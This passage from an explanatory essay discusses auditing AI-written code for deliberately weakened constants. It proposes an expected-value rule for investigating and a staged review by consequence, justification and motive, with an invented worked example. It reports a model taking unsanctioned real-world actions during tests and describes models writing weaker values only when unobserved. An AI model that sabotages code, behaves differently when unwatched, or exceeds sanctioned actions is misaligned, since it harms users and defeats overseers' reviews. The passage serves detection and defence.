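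The opposing view is that a saboteur and a confused model need different responses, even if they wrote the same bad value. Newer examples may correct an outdated habit, but a saboteur could weaken something else. In the test with open saboteurs, the human auditor said he would try hard to block a wide release of those models, which would be far out of proportion if the problem were only an outdated iteration count.

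Developers investigate causes after an incident. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs. The institute no longer leaves internet access on by default in such tests, which deals with the immediate danger. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) still examines the runs for evidence about the model's alignment, because the same model is used in many other places. Lindner and colleagues built a tool that runs targeted experiments to find the causes of an agent's misbehaviour.

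Reviewers also can't repair values that no one has examined. If a reviewer checks 50 of a program's 200 constants at random and finds one careless mistake, they might expect about three more among the other 150. A saboteur may not spread flaws so evenly, so the 50 would be a poor guide to the rest.

How much the cause matters therefore depends on what else the model could affect. Let p be the probability of sabotage, L the loss if sabotage goes undiscovered after the known flaw has been repaired, and C the cost of an investigation that would settle the matter. Investigating is worthwhile if

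p × L > C

If p is 0.5%, an investigation is worthwhile only if L is more than 200 times C. A small business with one password function should repair the line without investigating further. For a developer whose model writes code for millions of people, the ratio could easily exceed 200, and the developer also has better means of investigating.

### Consequence, justification, motive

The two views conflict less if a reviewer considers consequence first, then justification, then motive. The reviewer first sets aside every constant that could take any reasonable value without affecting the program's result or security. For each remaining constant, the reviewer looks for a justification, such as a specification, a repeatable measurement, or a decision pin recorded before the code was written, and replaces the value if there is no sound one. Only then does the reviewer use the methods of model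 forensics to investigate motive, in the few cases where the answer would change what happens next.

This order saves work, and each step also provides evidence about sabotage. In an invented example, a company has 100,000 constants, 100 of them sabotaged. All the sabotaged values matter, since a saboteur has little reason to alter one that doesn't, but only 5% of the ordinary ones do. Among the values that matter, the reviewer finds no sound justification for 75% of the sabotaged ones and 25% of the ordinary ones. Finally, the reviewer reruns the model with and without a statement that someone will check the code. For 40% of the remaining sabotaged values and 2% of the remaining ordinary ones, the model writes a weaker value only when the statement is absent.

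| Constants remaining | Sabotaged | Ordinary | Share sabotaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 99,900 | 0.1% |
| Those that matter | 100 | 4,995 | 2% |
| Those without a sound justification | 75 | 1,249 | 6% |
| Those that weaken only when nobody is checking | 30 | 25 | 55% |

Each percentage applies to the values that remain after the previous step, so the calculation doesn't require the steps to be independent. The motive test, which takes a lot of work, is needed for 1,324 constants instead of 100,000. It misses 45 of the sabotaged values that reach it, but the reviewer has already replaced those. The 25 sabotaged values with an apparently sound justification are the more serious loss because they stay in the code. To reduce that number, the reviewer has to repeat measurements and look up specifications instead of accepting a comment that mentions them.

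The consequence step is less informative for settings that models often get wrong in ordinary work, such as Flask's debug mode. The likelihood ratio for that setting could be at most about 2, compared with at most 20 for the 5% in the example.

Replacing a value before asking why the model wrote it can also destroy evidence. The reviewer should first save the original code, the request, the session log, and the model's exact version and settings, because an investigator cannot rerun the task without them.
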